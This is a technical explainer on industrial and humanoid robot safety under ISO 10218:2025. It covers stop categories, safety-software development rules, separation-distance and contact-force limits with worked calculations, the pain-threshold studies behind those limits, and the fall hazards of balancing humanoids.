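ISO also allows mechanical stops and electro-mechanical limits such as switches. A mechanical stop, such as a steel block, works without software but restricts only the joint it blocks. A software boundary can follow the edge of a bench, and it can change during the work cycle, which ISO calls dynamic limiting. Universal Robots lets an external signal switch on a safety plane, but warns that the arm may already be too close to stop before crossing it. In that case the arm stops beyond the plane, within its set stopping time and distance.

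Some limits also slow the arm in advance. The stopping-distance monitor continuously calculates how far the arm would travel if it had to stop, and reduces the speed if the result approaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 mm, the system takes 50 ms to react and the arm brakes at 10 m/s². If the arm keeps a constant speed v until it brakes, the highest permissible speed satisfies

0.05v + v²/20 = 0.1,

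which gives v = 1 m/s. An arm with weaker brakes or a heavier load would have to move more slowly. According to Universal Robots, users who activate the stopping-time and stopping-distance monitors do not need to check stopping performance periodically.

#### Standstill and restart

A robot that has stopped with its power on can start again if the motion software commands it. In monitored standstill, the safety controller guards against this by checking that the joints stay still and cutting the power if they move. A robot waiting for a worker to load a part can therefore keep its motors on and resume quickly.

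When a worker leaves the zone or power returns after a cut, the robot must not resume simply because the reason for the stop has gone. The restart interlock prevents this, since someone may still be standing where the scanner cannot detect them. Universal Robots lets the integrator choose between automatic resumption and a manual reset after a protective stop. Automatic resumption can suit the bench, where the worker only reaches in with an arm and the scanner covers the whole opening. In a cell that a person can walk into, a manual reset from outside is safer.

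A start command from a second control panel would be just as dangerous. KAN notes that only one control station, including any for remote access, may be active at a time.

#### The enabling device

A technician teaching the robot inside the safeguarded space has to hold the enabling switch in its middle position. Letting go and squeezing hard both stop the robot, because a frightened person may do either. According to KAN, any portable control station that can start a movement on a Class II robot, including a tablet or smartphone, needs both this switch and an emergency stop.

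The enabling switch protects the technician only if the robot is in the right mode. On Universal Robots' arms, the enabling function has no effect in automatic mode. The user interface determines the mode unless the integrator has connected an external mode switch, which the company recommends. To address the same problem, ISO treats activating a mode as a safety function, but not selecting it on the screen.

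### The three ways to stop

A monitor protects people only if the stop that follows works. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. IEC 61800-5-2 defines matching stop functions for the drives, the electronic units that feed current to the motors.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drive cuts motor power at once, and mechanical brakes and friction stop the arm | Safe torque off (STO) |
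| 1 | The motors brake the arm under power, then the drive cuts the power | Safe stop 1 (SS1), ending in STO |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm under power, and the power stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2), ending in safe operating stop |

Safe torque off prevents the drive from supplying the energy that would turn the motor. It does not hold the joint in place, so the brakes must do that. It also does not isolate the motor electrically, so an electrician must still disconnect the supply before working on the wiring.

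A drive can provide monitored standstill with a safe operating stop, in which the motor holds its position under power and the drive checks that the motor does not move more than a set amount.

The fifth function, safely limited speed (SLS), keeps a running motor below a set speed. On a robot, limiting each motor separately does not directly limit the tool's speed. A joint turning at 15° per second moves a tool one metre away at about 0.26 m/s, but if a second joint turns in the same direction, the tool moves faster. The safety controller therefore has to calculate the tool's speed from the motion of all the joints.

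Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but the arm may leave its planned path, and its brakes wear with each hard stop. In category 1, the motors help slow the arm along its path. Category 2 also allows a quick restart, which is useful if a worker interrupts the robot every minute. An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops triggered by a scanner or light curtain. If the arm detects a fault in its own safety system, it cuts the power, since a category 2 stop would leave people dependent on the system that has just failed. A humanoid may fall when a stop cuts its power, so no category is safe in every situation for balancing robots.

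In category 1 and 2 stops, ordinary drive or motion software may control the braking, so a software fault that triggers the stop could also prevent the arm from slowing down. IEC 61800-5-2 allows a version of safe stop 1 that starts a timer and cuts the power when the time runs out, without checking whether the motor is slowing. With a 300 ms timer and a bug that keeps accelerating the arm at 5 m/s², the arm would gain 1.5 m/s before losing power. Another version is much safer against this kind of fault because it monitors the deceleration and cuts the power as soon as the speed departs from the expected curve.

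### One fault from start to rest

Suppose a technician is teaching the arm at the 0.25 m/s limit when a bug in the motion software accelerates it at 5 m/s². The safety system takes 50 ms to detect the excess speed and start braking, and the arm then slows at 10 m/s². These figures are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The arm starts to exceed the limit | 0.25 m/s | 0 mm |
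| 50 ms | Braking starts | 0.50 m/s | 19 mm |
| 100 ms | The arm comes to rest | 0 m/s | 31 mm |

For an initial speed v, an acceleration a, a reaction time t and a braking rate b, the total distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the arm travels before braking starts, 12.5 + 6.25 = 18.75 mm. The last term is the braking distance, 12.5 mm, so the total is 31.25 mm. Without the bug, an arm stopping from 0.25 m/s under the same conditions would travel about 16 mm.

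The arm therefore reaches twice its speed limit even though every part of the safety system works. It would still be accelerating when it hit the technician's hand if the hand were 15 mm away, but would have slowed to about 0.16 m/s if the hand were 30 mm away. To find the highest speed at which the arm could hit somebody, an integrator has to calculate the peak speed rather than use the limit.

Reaction time has a large effect. Doubling it to 100 ms would raise the arm's peak speed to 0.75 m/s and its travel from 31 mm to 78 mm. Halving the braking rate to 5 m/s² instead would increase the travel to only 44 mm. Tolerances also add distance. If the monitor reacted only at 0.30 m/s, the arm would travel about 39 mm after passing 0.25 m/s.

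The enabling switch alone would be a poor substitute for the monitor. If the technician took a quarter of a second to release the switch and the arm then braked at once, the arm would still reach 1.5 m/s and travel about 33 cm before stopping.

### Rules for the safety software

The safety controller also runs software, and a bug there can disable the protection. An engineer who commented in ELE Times on a 2019 draft of ISO 10218 argued that systematic failures are a greater concern than random hardware failures in complex technology. He gave this as one of his objections to the old requirement for redundant hardware in every safety function.

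Under ISO 13849-1, development starts with a written specification of each safety function, including what triggers it, what it must do and how quickly. Annex C of ISO 10218-1 lists the triggering event and intended result for each safety function, which gives a robot maker a starting point. The developers then divide the design into small modules, write the code, and test the modules against the design and the finished system against the specification.

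At the levels robots usually need, ISO 13849-1 also requires developers to separate the safety software from other software, follow coding rules, and have the code reviewed for how control passes through it. They must test how the software behaves at its limits and with invalid inputs, and keep a record of every version.

The choice of programming language depends on who writes the software. An integrator usually connects ready-made blocks, such as one for an emergency stop and another for a reset, in a limited language designed for safety controllers. This leaves fewer ways to make a mistake than a general language. A manufacturer writing the controller's internal software needs a general language such as C, and often allows only a restricted subset of it. Typical rules forbid requesting new memory while the program runs, because the request might fail when a stop is needed.

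IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, ranks development techniques for each SIL. For SIL 2, it highly recommends tests that execute every statement in the program at least once, and for SIL 3, tests that take every branch at each decision point. ISO 10218-1 lists the hardware part, IEC 61508-2, among its normative references, but not the software part. The link to the software part is indirect, through ISO 13849-1, which refers to it for embedded software at PL e.

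Some manufacturers also use diverse channels, with different processors or programs written by separate teams. If one program contains a coding mistake, the other may still stop the robot. For this reason, ISO 13849-1 allows less strict software measures at PL e when the two channels differ in specification, design and code. However, separate teams can make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran a million tests on each. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. It is therefore hard to predict how much diversity reduces the risk of a common fault.

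The limits stored in the controller need protection as well. ISO 13849-1 requires a dedicated tool for setting safety parameters, with a password or similar safeguard against unauthorised changes. The tool must also reject values outside the valid range and detect data that becomes corrupted or incomplete on the way to the controller. Someone then has to confirm that the controller stored the intended values.

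Later changes can introduce new faults, so developers must work out which safety functions a change could affect and repeat the relevant reviews and tests. This makes safety software slow and expensive to modify. KEBA estimates that developing and certifying a safety solution can take several years, and expects many small and medium-sized robot makers to buy one from a supplier.

These rules make mistakes less likely but do not prove that none remain. A company can follow every rule and still implement the wrong requirement, because the tests check the program against a specification that may be wrong.

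### What the monitors miss

Many faults in motion software never make the robot exceed a limit, so the safety controller does not detect them. The arm at the bench might put a housing down in the wrong place, move slowly into the worker's hand while staying inside its permitted zone, or open its gripper too early and drop a housing on someone's foot. Where such a fault could hurt someone, the integrator has to add another measure, such as a gripper that holds its load without power or a force limit low enough for contact.

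A stop may also leave the tool running. On Universal Robots' arms, the protective stop does not affect the tool's electrical signals, whereas the emergency stop switches them off. Leaving the signals on keeps a gripper from dropping its load, but a spinning cutter would need its own protective stop.

A wrong tool setting can make both the motion software and the safety controller miscalculate. The tool centre point is the point on the tool whose position and speed the robot calculates. Suppose a technician fits a longer tool without changing this setting. The old tip was 0.8 m from the turning joint, and the new one is 1.1 m away. When the safety controller calculates a tip speed of 250 mm/s, the real tip is moving at 344 mm/s, and it may also reach 30 cm past a safety plane.

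ISO defines the payload as the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the tool and the workpiece. If the payload setting is 2 kg too low, the unaccounted weight is about 20 N, which can distort the robot's estimate of contact force. The arm may also take longer to stop than the safety controller calculates. Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on the tool centre point and the payload, but two correctly working channels cannot detect the error if both use the same wrong value.

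The integrator can also set the safety limits wrongly. Restricting each setting to a valid range prevents absurd values, but it doesn't detect a safety plane that is half a metre out of place. ISO's final draft of Part 2 therefore has one clause on setting the parameters of safety functions and another on verifying those settings. The most convincing check is to move the arm slowly toward each boundary and measure where it stops. The integrator should repeat this check after any change to the tool, the bench or the robot's base.

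Settings that change during operation need a similar check. Universal Robots lets an external signal switch the arm to stricter limits, for example when a person approaches, but the change can take up to 500 ms. An arm moving at 1 m/s could travel half a metre in that time, so the signal has to come early enough to allow for this delay.

### Tampering and the cybersecurity clause

An intruder with access only to the motion software can command dangerous movements, but the safety controller should stop those that exceed its limits, just as it would if a bug caused them. The danger is greater if the intruder can change the limits. In *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive showed that this is possible. He broke into a Universal Robots arm over the network and replaced its safety settings file with one made to produce the same checksum.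 Integrators record this checksum to detect changes, so the arm would have passed that check with altered limits.

ISO 10218:2025 requires a cybersecurity assessment of how somebody could gain access to the robot and what harm could follow. Under Part 2, if the assessment shows that a threat could create a safety risk, the integrator must prevent unauthorised access to the control system.

Accounts of the final draft of Part 1 differ on what manufacturers must do. Nelson Shea, who led the committee, wrote that the draft requires an assessment but describes no specific measures. KAN reported that it lists appropriate measures for manufacturers. Both point to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for details. ISO does not list that series as a normative reference in Part 1, so the series serves as guidance.

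IEC 62443 defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 cover skilled attackers with more resources. Nelson Shea's "reasonable guess" was that parts that can affect safety, such as those that start or stop the robot or change its safety settings, would need level 2, and other parts level 1. KAN also considers these levels generally adequate. Apa's attack, which combined several weaknesses and a forged checksum, probably took more skill than level 2 assumes.

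The EU's new Machinery Regulation will also require manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and machines will have to record evidence of interventions in that software or data. KAN noted that the final drafts of ISO 10218 did not support some of the new cybersecurity requirements for hardware, so a robot maker that follows the standard may still have to do more to comply with the law.

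## Limits on distance and contact force

A safety plane protects the worker at the bench only if they stay on the side away from the robot. Some tasks require the worker and the robot to share a space, such as when the worker guides a heavy part into place or hands the robot its next workpiece. For these collaborative applications, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets requirements for hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring (SSM), and power and force limiting (PFL).

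Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, and report that the 2011 edition named these methods in a brief clause without saying how to carry them out. ISO (2025) notes that the safety functions can be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device, or combine the two.

Each method protects people only if the safety controller keeps the speed, distance or force within its limit, whatever the motion software commands.

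### Hand-guided control

In a typical cycle, the robot carries a part to the handover point and waits in monitored standstill. The worker steps in, grips a handle near the tool and presses an enabling switch, and the arm then moves as the worker pushes it. When the worker lets go, the arm stops, and it resumes automatic work only after the worker has left.

Distance cannot protect someone who is holding the robot, so the main safeguards are the enabling switch and a speed limit. DGUV states that in collaborative operation the safety controller must always monitor the reduced speed. If a bug made the arm push toward the worker instead of following the handle, an arm moving at 250 mm/s would travel about 6 cm in the quarter of a second the worker might need to release the switch. At 1 m/s it would travel 25 cm, which could be enough to pin the worker against a fixture.

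### Speed and separation monitoring

SSM relies on a sensor, such as a laser scanner, that measures how far away a person is. The robot must come to rest before the person can reach it, even if the two are moving straight toward each other. The smallest distance at which this still works is the protective separation distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_b + C + Z_h + Z_r

The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in a binding annex of Part 2. In the example below, a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then brakes evenly over 0.3 s.

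| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_b | The robot's braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.10 m |
| Z_h | Error in the person's measured position | 0.06 m |
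| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.04 m |
| S | Total | 1.09 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. At 0.25 m/s with the same brakes, the required distance falls to about 0.51 m, so an integrator can slow the robot in steps as someone comes closer.

The allowance C depends heavily on where the sensor is mounted. A scanner near the floor detects a worker's ankles, but an outstretched hand may be far ahead of them. If the hand can be 0.85 m ahead, the total distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.84 m.

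#### When the distance is too short

Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the required distance would be 1.61 m. If the integrator left it at 1.09 m, the robot would still be moving at about 0.57 m/s when it reached the person, even if no measurement errors used up the allowances. An integrator who adds a slower sensor or network link therefore has to recalculate the distance.

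Late detection has a similar effect. If a stack of pallets hides the worker until they are 0.6 m away, the robot will still be moving at about 0.52 m/s on contact. If the sensor never detects the worker, the robot will not brake, however large the separation distance is.

The assumed walking speed can also be too low. Part 2 takes its approach speeds from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. According to CSA Group's summary of that edition, *ISO 13855:2010*, the speeds cover walking and arm movements but not running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m while the robot reacted and braked, which raises the total to 1.65 m. For a humanoid, the distance would also have to allow for its reach if it fell.

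#### What the calculation needs from the software

The formula has to use a robot speed that the safety controller enforces, because the motion software might drive the robot faster than programmed. Suppose a bug accelerates the robot at 5 m/s² during the 0.1 s before braking starts. It would then brake from 1.5 m/s, and the required distance would be 1.54 m. If ordinary software controls the braking, the formula also has to allow for a bug that lengthens the braking distance.

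The integrator can check the result on the finished cell. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol for arms with 3D laser sensors, uses a high-speed camera for this check.

### Power and force limiting

With power and force limiting (PFL), a robot can work without a fence and may touch people. IBF Solutions reports that PFL has become much more important in practice in recent years. The limits on force and pressure depend on whether the person can move away and on the size of the contact area.

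ISO defines a quasi-static contact as one that can clamp a body part between a moving part of the robot and something else, such as a hand between the gripper and the fixture. In a transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when the arm bumps a shoulder in open space. People tolerate a brief impact better than steady pressure, so the limits for transient contact are twice those for quasi-static contact on most of the body, but they are not raised for the skull, forehead and face.

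A contact has to stay within both force and pressure limits because they protect against different injuries. A padded arm pressing hard on the chest can injure deeper tissue or knock the person over, even if the pressure at any one point is low. A narrow edge can hurt the skin with little total force.

The table gives some of the values in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to designing PFL applications. Where the pressure limit varies within a region, the table gives the range. Stiffness is the force needed to compress the tissue by one millimetre.

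| Body region | Clamping force | Free-impact force | Clamping pressure | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
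| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |

Even though there are limit values for the head, DGUV says the layout should keep the robot away from it, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. Part 2 also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

#### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator needs to know how fast the arm may move without exceeding these forces. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this speed limit step by step. It models the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, and the soft tissue as a spring of stiffness k between them.

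When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force is highest at that moment. If v is the speed at which the two approached each other, the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½mv², where m is the reduced mass:

m = m_H × m_R / (m_H + m_R)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

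v = F / √(k × m)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts that carries a 5 kg gripper and workpiece therefore counts as 15 kg. For this arm, the free-impact limits give the following speeds:

| | Hand | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit F | 280 N | 280 N | 65 N |
| Stiffness k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
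| Body mass m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg | 4.4 kg |
| Reduced mass m | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Highest speed v | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The body masses come from ISO/TS 15066. They represent the part of the body that resists the impact, and some are much larger than the mass of the body part itself. The thigh, for example, counts as 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull the leg back. These constants still apply under the 2025 edition. Zanella et al. and Hartmann et al. both report that ISO moved the limits unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. The annex is informative, but the binding text refers to it.

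The hand has the same force limit as the chest and stiffer tissue, but the robot arm may hit it at more than twice the speed because the hand is light and easily pushed aside. The speed v includes the person's own movement, so if a worker reaches toward the robot at 1 m/s, the robot may move toward the hand at only 0.35 m/s to stay within the hand's limit of 1.35 m/s.

#### When the hand cannot move away

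A clamped hand cannot recoil, so the arm has to stop against the tissue. Zanella and colleagues argue that the body mass should then count as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 15 kg. The clamping limit of 140 N then allows a speed of at most 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the speed allowed for a free hand.

ISO/TS 15066 has been criticised for lowering only the force limit when a body part is clamped, without also adjusting the masses in the calculation. For a hand caught against a fixture, its method would permit 0.67 m/s, five times the limit obtained when the masses are adjusted too. DGUV allows a short peak up to the free-impact limit when a clamping contact begins, which would raise the stricter limit to 0.26 m/s, but the ISO/TS 15066 result is still far too high. The error is much smaller for the chest, which is treated as a 40 kg mass and so barely moves out of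 the way even when it is free to move.

The robot's effective mass is uncertain too. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the ISO estimate was often too cautious but missed some hazards, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Calculating the effective mass continuously would let the arm move faster in favourable postures, but this requires predicting where the contact will occur.

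In most installations, the robot cannot tell which body part it might hit, so it has to keep to the limit for the face. For a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculate speed limits of 0.15 m/s in free space and 0.10 m/s where clamping is possible. Integrators can avoid such low speeds by using safety planes to keep the arm below head height.

#### Why the speed limit has to work first

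Many PFL arms detect a collision from the torque in their joints and then stop. This response is too slow to limit the peak force of the impact. In the contact model, the force peaks after (π/2) × √(m/k), which is about 4 ms for the hand and 33 ms for the chest. A safety system with a reaction time of 50 ms would not have started to brake by then. The peak depends on how fast the arm was moving when it hit, and the force monitor limits how hard the arm keeps pressing afterwards.

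The monitored speed limit therefore has to hold before contact, whatever the motion software does. If a bug can increase the arm's speed by 0.25 m/s before the safety controller responds, as in the previous section's example, an integrator who wants to stay below 0.54 m/s at the chest should set the limit at 0.29 m/s.

### The experiments behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz by Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. They pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, aged 18 to 66, and increased the force steadily until the person signalled that it was starting to hurt. A film on the probe recorded the pressure.

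Pain thresholds varied widely among subjects. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the median threshold at the pad of the non-dominant index finger was 185 N/cm². A tenth of the subjects felt pain at 84 N/cm² or less, while another tenth felt none below 341 N/cm². Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference. The researchers counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements.

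The limit for that fingertip is 270 N/cm², well above the median. DGUV set the pressure limits at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the subjects would already have felt pain at the limit. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, says the limits are meant to keep unintended contact from going beyond the onset of pain, and the third quartile fits that purpose poorly. The small number of bruises suggests that contact at the limit would hurt many people but injure few.

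DGUV's researchers took the force limits from 180 publications on injuries and chose values below the threshold of even minor injury. The doubling for free impact also came from earlier publications, which mostly reported factors greater than two.

#### Objections and replies

Behrens and colleagues describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary. They also point out that the Mainz experiments tested only clamping by a fairly sharp object, so the results do not directly support limits for free impact or blunt contact. DGUV itself warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

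DGUV responded by paying for further experiments, which Behrens and Pliske carried out with groups of 10 to 40 volunteers (*Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2019). For clamping, they used the same type of device as the Mainz team. For impacts, they built a pendulum that struck the volunteer about 0.01 m/s faster each time, until the person said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they could not tense their muscles in advance. The researchers used both a narrow metal probe and a wide foam one to separate pressure limits from force limits.

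The researchers concluded that they had enough data to set reliable limits for both kinds of contact, but they did not test the neck muscle because a blow there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. For untested body parts, DGUV (2018) estimated limits from the other data and judged them conservative enough.

The new results have not yet changed the standard. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve, but the 2025 edition kept the old ones. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees have the data and will consider them in the next revision. Later work also leaves gaps. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, for example, covers impacts at only two points on the body, in 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

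### Measuring contact on a real installation

A calculation is only a starting point, because the actual contact depends on the arm's particular gripper, path and posture. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not. An informative annex describes the method, and ISO (2023) has published a separate specification on the instruments and their calibration.

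The measuring device imitates a body part. It has a spring with the stiffness of the tissue, a soft pad in place of skin and muscle, and sensors for force and pressure. DGUV describes a procedure along these lines:

1. Use the risk assessment to choose the places where contact is likely, such as between the gripper and the fixture.
2. Fix the device there, with the right spring and pad for the body part.
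3. Switch off any limits in the robot that are not safety functions, or assume the worst values they would otherwise prevent.
4. Run the robot into the device and record the force at least 1,000 times a second.
5. Compare the first peak with the free-impact limit and any lasting force with the clamping limit.

Step 3 accounts for software faults. The motion software may normally slow the arm near the fixture, but the integrator cannot count on it. If the results are too high, the integrator first lowers the monitored speed and force. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by adding padding or using a more elastic gripper.

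The fixed device simulates a clamped hand, so testing with it should reveal the danger that the simple calculation misses, but it overstates the force on a free hand. In the contact model, the 15 kg arm at 1.35 m/s would exert 280 N on a hand that recoils but about 1,430 N on a fixed device with the same spring. The integrator has to correct for this difference or run the arm much more slowly.

Measurement also comes late in a project. Roland Behrens told The Robot Report that integrators have to wait until the cell is almost finished to set the robot's speed, and must verify it again if they change the program. DGUV recommends yearly inspections because worn joints and brakes can change the contact forces.

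### How a tool or workpiece defeats a compliant arm

Suppose an edge of the metal housing that the arm carries presses on only 0.1 cm² of the back of the worker's hand. If the force monitor stops the arm at 140 N, as it should for a clamped hand, the pressure under the edge will be 1,400 N/cm², which exceeds the limit of 190 N/cm² at that point on the non-dominant hand.

To meet the pressure limit, the clamping force would have to stay below 19 N. The 15 kg arm would then have to move at about 0.02 m/s, which is too slow for most work. Even if the hand were free to move, the arm's top speed would drop from 1.35 m/s to 0.18 m/s.

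Zanella and colleagues note that the permissible speed rises in proportion to the contact area, so blunting the edge at first allows a much higher speed. Behrens and Pliske explain that above a certain area the force limit determines the permissible speed, and a larger surface brings no further gain. For the back of the hand, that area is about 0.74 cm² (140 N divided by 190 N/cm²). Blades are a different problem because the experiments measured pain from pressure, not cuts.

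A heavy workpiece adds to the robot's effective mass. If the arm carried 15 kg instead of 5 kg, the highest speed would fall from 0.54 to 0.45 m/s at the chest and from 0.13 to 0.10 m/s for a clamped hand. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for PFL.

Several contacts can also together exceed a limit that each one meets separately. If a two-armed robot traps a worker against a wall and each arm presses on the chest with 100 N, neither arm reaches the clamping limit of 140 N, but the chest bears 200 N. The contact model has only one spring, and Zanella and colleagues call for more detailed models that can represent such cases.

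If the arm estimates force from joint torque, the force needed to stop it also depends on where contact occurs. A joint that stops at 50 Nm will react to 50 N on a tool one metre away. If the arm traps a hand 10 cm from the joint, the force can reach 500 N before that joint stops. Other joints may react sooner, but the integrator should measure the force there too, or close the gap so that a hand does not fit.

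If the integrator cannot make the tool or workpiece harmless, SSM can keep people away while the robot moves. Hartmann and colleagues expect SSM or ordinary fences to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

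## Stopping a robot that must balance

Speed monitors, safety planes, separation distances and force limits all rely on the safety controller stopping the arm and the arm then staying where it is. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance with its leg motors, so a stop that disables them can make the robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

### Why a stopped humanoid may not be safe

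In 2025, a study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, found that the specialised robot safety standards rest on an unstated assumption that the robot's base is fixed or stable by itself (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). The conventional safe state for an arm on such a base is power off with the joints braked. But the group concludes that designers of humanoids must assume a locked pose is unstable.

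A standing object stays up only while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area that its points of contact with the floor enclose. A humanoid with locked joints is in effect a statue with small feet. The average humanoid in the group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Suppose its mass is spread evenly and its toes reach 10 cm in front of its centre of mass. A push F from behind, 1.3 m above the floor, tips it over if

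F × 1.3 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.10,

which gives F ≈ 50 N. A worker who bumps into the robot could easily push that hard. If the joints lock while the robot is moving forward at more than about 0.4 m/s, it tips over its toes without any push, even with both feet on the ground. In mid-step it has only one foot down and its centre of mass may already be outside that foot.

According to Prather and Keller, most safety standards say that "no new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". Cutting a biped's power breaks that rule whenever someone is close enough to be hit as it falls. Stopping it with the power on can also break the rule, because the robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to keep its balance, and could hit someone in doing so. The study group argues that designers cannot eliminate the hazards of instability in these robots and can only reduce the risk and judge whether what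 remains is acceptable.

A humanoid has safe states, such as sitting or lying on the floor, but it cannot reach them instantly from any posture, and it needs power and working controls to get there gently.

### How hard a humanoid falls

Treat the average humanoid as a uniform rod of length L = 1.63 m and mass m = 66 kg that pivots at the feet. Its centre of mass starts at half its height, so a fall to the floor releases

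E = mgL/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 J.

The 15 kg arm in the previous section has a kinetic energy of about 2 J at 0.54 m/s, the highest speed at which it is allowed to hit a person's chest.

A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3. Setting ½(mL²/3)ω² equal to mgL/2 gives the angular speed ω = √(3g/L), and the head lands at

v = ωL = √(3gL) ≈ 6.9 m/s.

The mass cancels out, so a lighter robot of the same height lands just as fast.

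The head would hit a standing person earlier in the fall and at a lower speed. When the rod has tilted by an angle θ, its head is moving at √(3gL(1 − cos θ)) and has travelled L sin θ sideways. The last column below applies the contact model for arms with an effective mass of 22 kg, because the effective mass at the free end of a hinged rod is a third of the rod's total mass.

| Person's distance from the robot's feet | Height of contact | Likely body part | Speed of the robot's head | Highest speed under the arm limits |
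|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.55 m | Face | 1.5 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.29 m | Chest | 3.2 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.64 m | Thigh | 5.4 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

The fall is 7 to 12 times as fast as the limits allow. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the limits were written for single arms in planned collaborative tasks. Prather and Keller say that nobody yet knows how to apply the limits to a humanoid, and that they generally don't cover chance contact with a bystander.

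The danger continues after the impact. If the robot comes to rest with its feet on the floor and its head end across somebody's chest, about half its weight, or 320 N, presses on the chest, where the clamping limit is 140 N.

#### What the model leaves out

When a real humanoid loses power, its knees may fold, so that it slumps and lands more slowly and closer to its feet than the rigid rod. Its body also has some thickness, so its centre of mass stops above the floor and the fall releases a little less energy. Other simplifications make the result too low. Walking at 1 m/s adds another 33 J to the fall, and a heavy torso raises the centre of mass. An outstretched arm or a box held in front extends the reach of the fall, so the danger radius is at least the robot's height.

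Many working robots are also heavier than the average. An earlier version of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, weighed about 140 lb (64 kg) and stood 5 feet 9 inches tall, according to The Robot Report. Its successor, Digit 5, weighs 284 lb (129 kg) and is nearly six feet tall, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). In the rod model, the energy of a fall rises from about 550 J for the earlier version to 1,140 J for Digit 5, while the head speed barely changes.

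#### Adding the fall to the separation distance

The separation distance calculated in the previous section was 1.09 m, for a person walking at 1.6 m/s toward a robot that moves at 1 m/s and stops within 0.4 s. A person can safely walk up to an arm once it is at rest, but a humanoid that stopped just as quickly could still fall while standing under power, so the distance has to allow for a fall as well.

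| What the distance allows for | Distance |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before the person reaches it | 1.09 m |
| It then falls toward the person, who has also stopped | 1.09 + 1.63 = 2.72 m |
| It then falls while the person keeps walking toward it | 2.72 + 1.92 = 4.64 m |

The last row uses an assumed fall time of 1.2 s, which is how long the rod takes to reach the floor from a lean of 5°. The person covers 1.92 m in that time.

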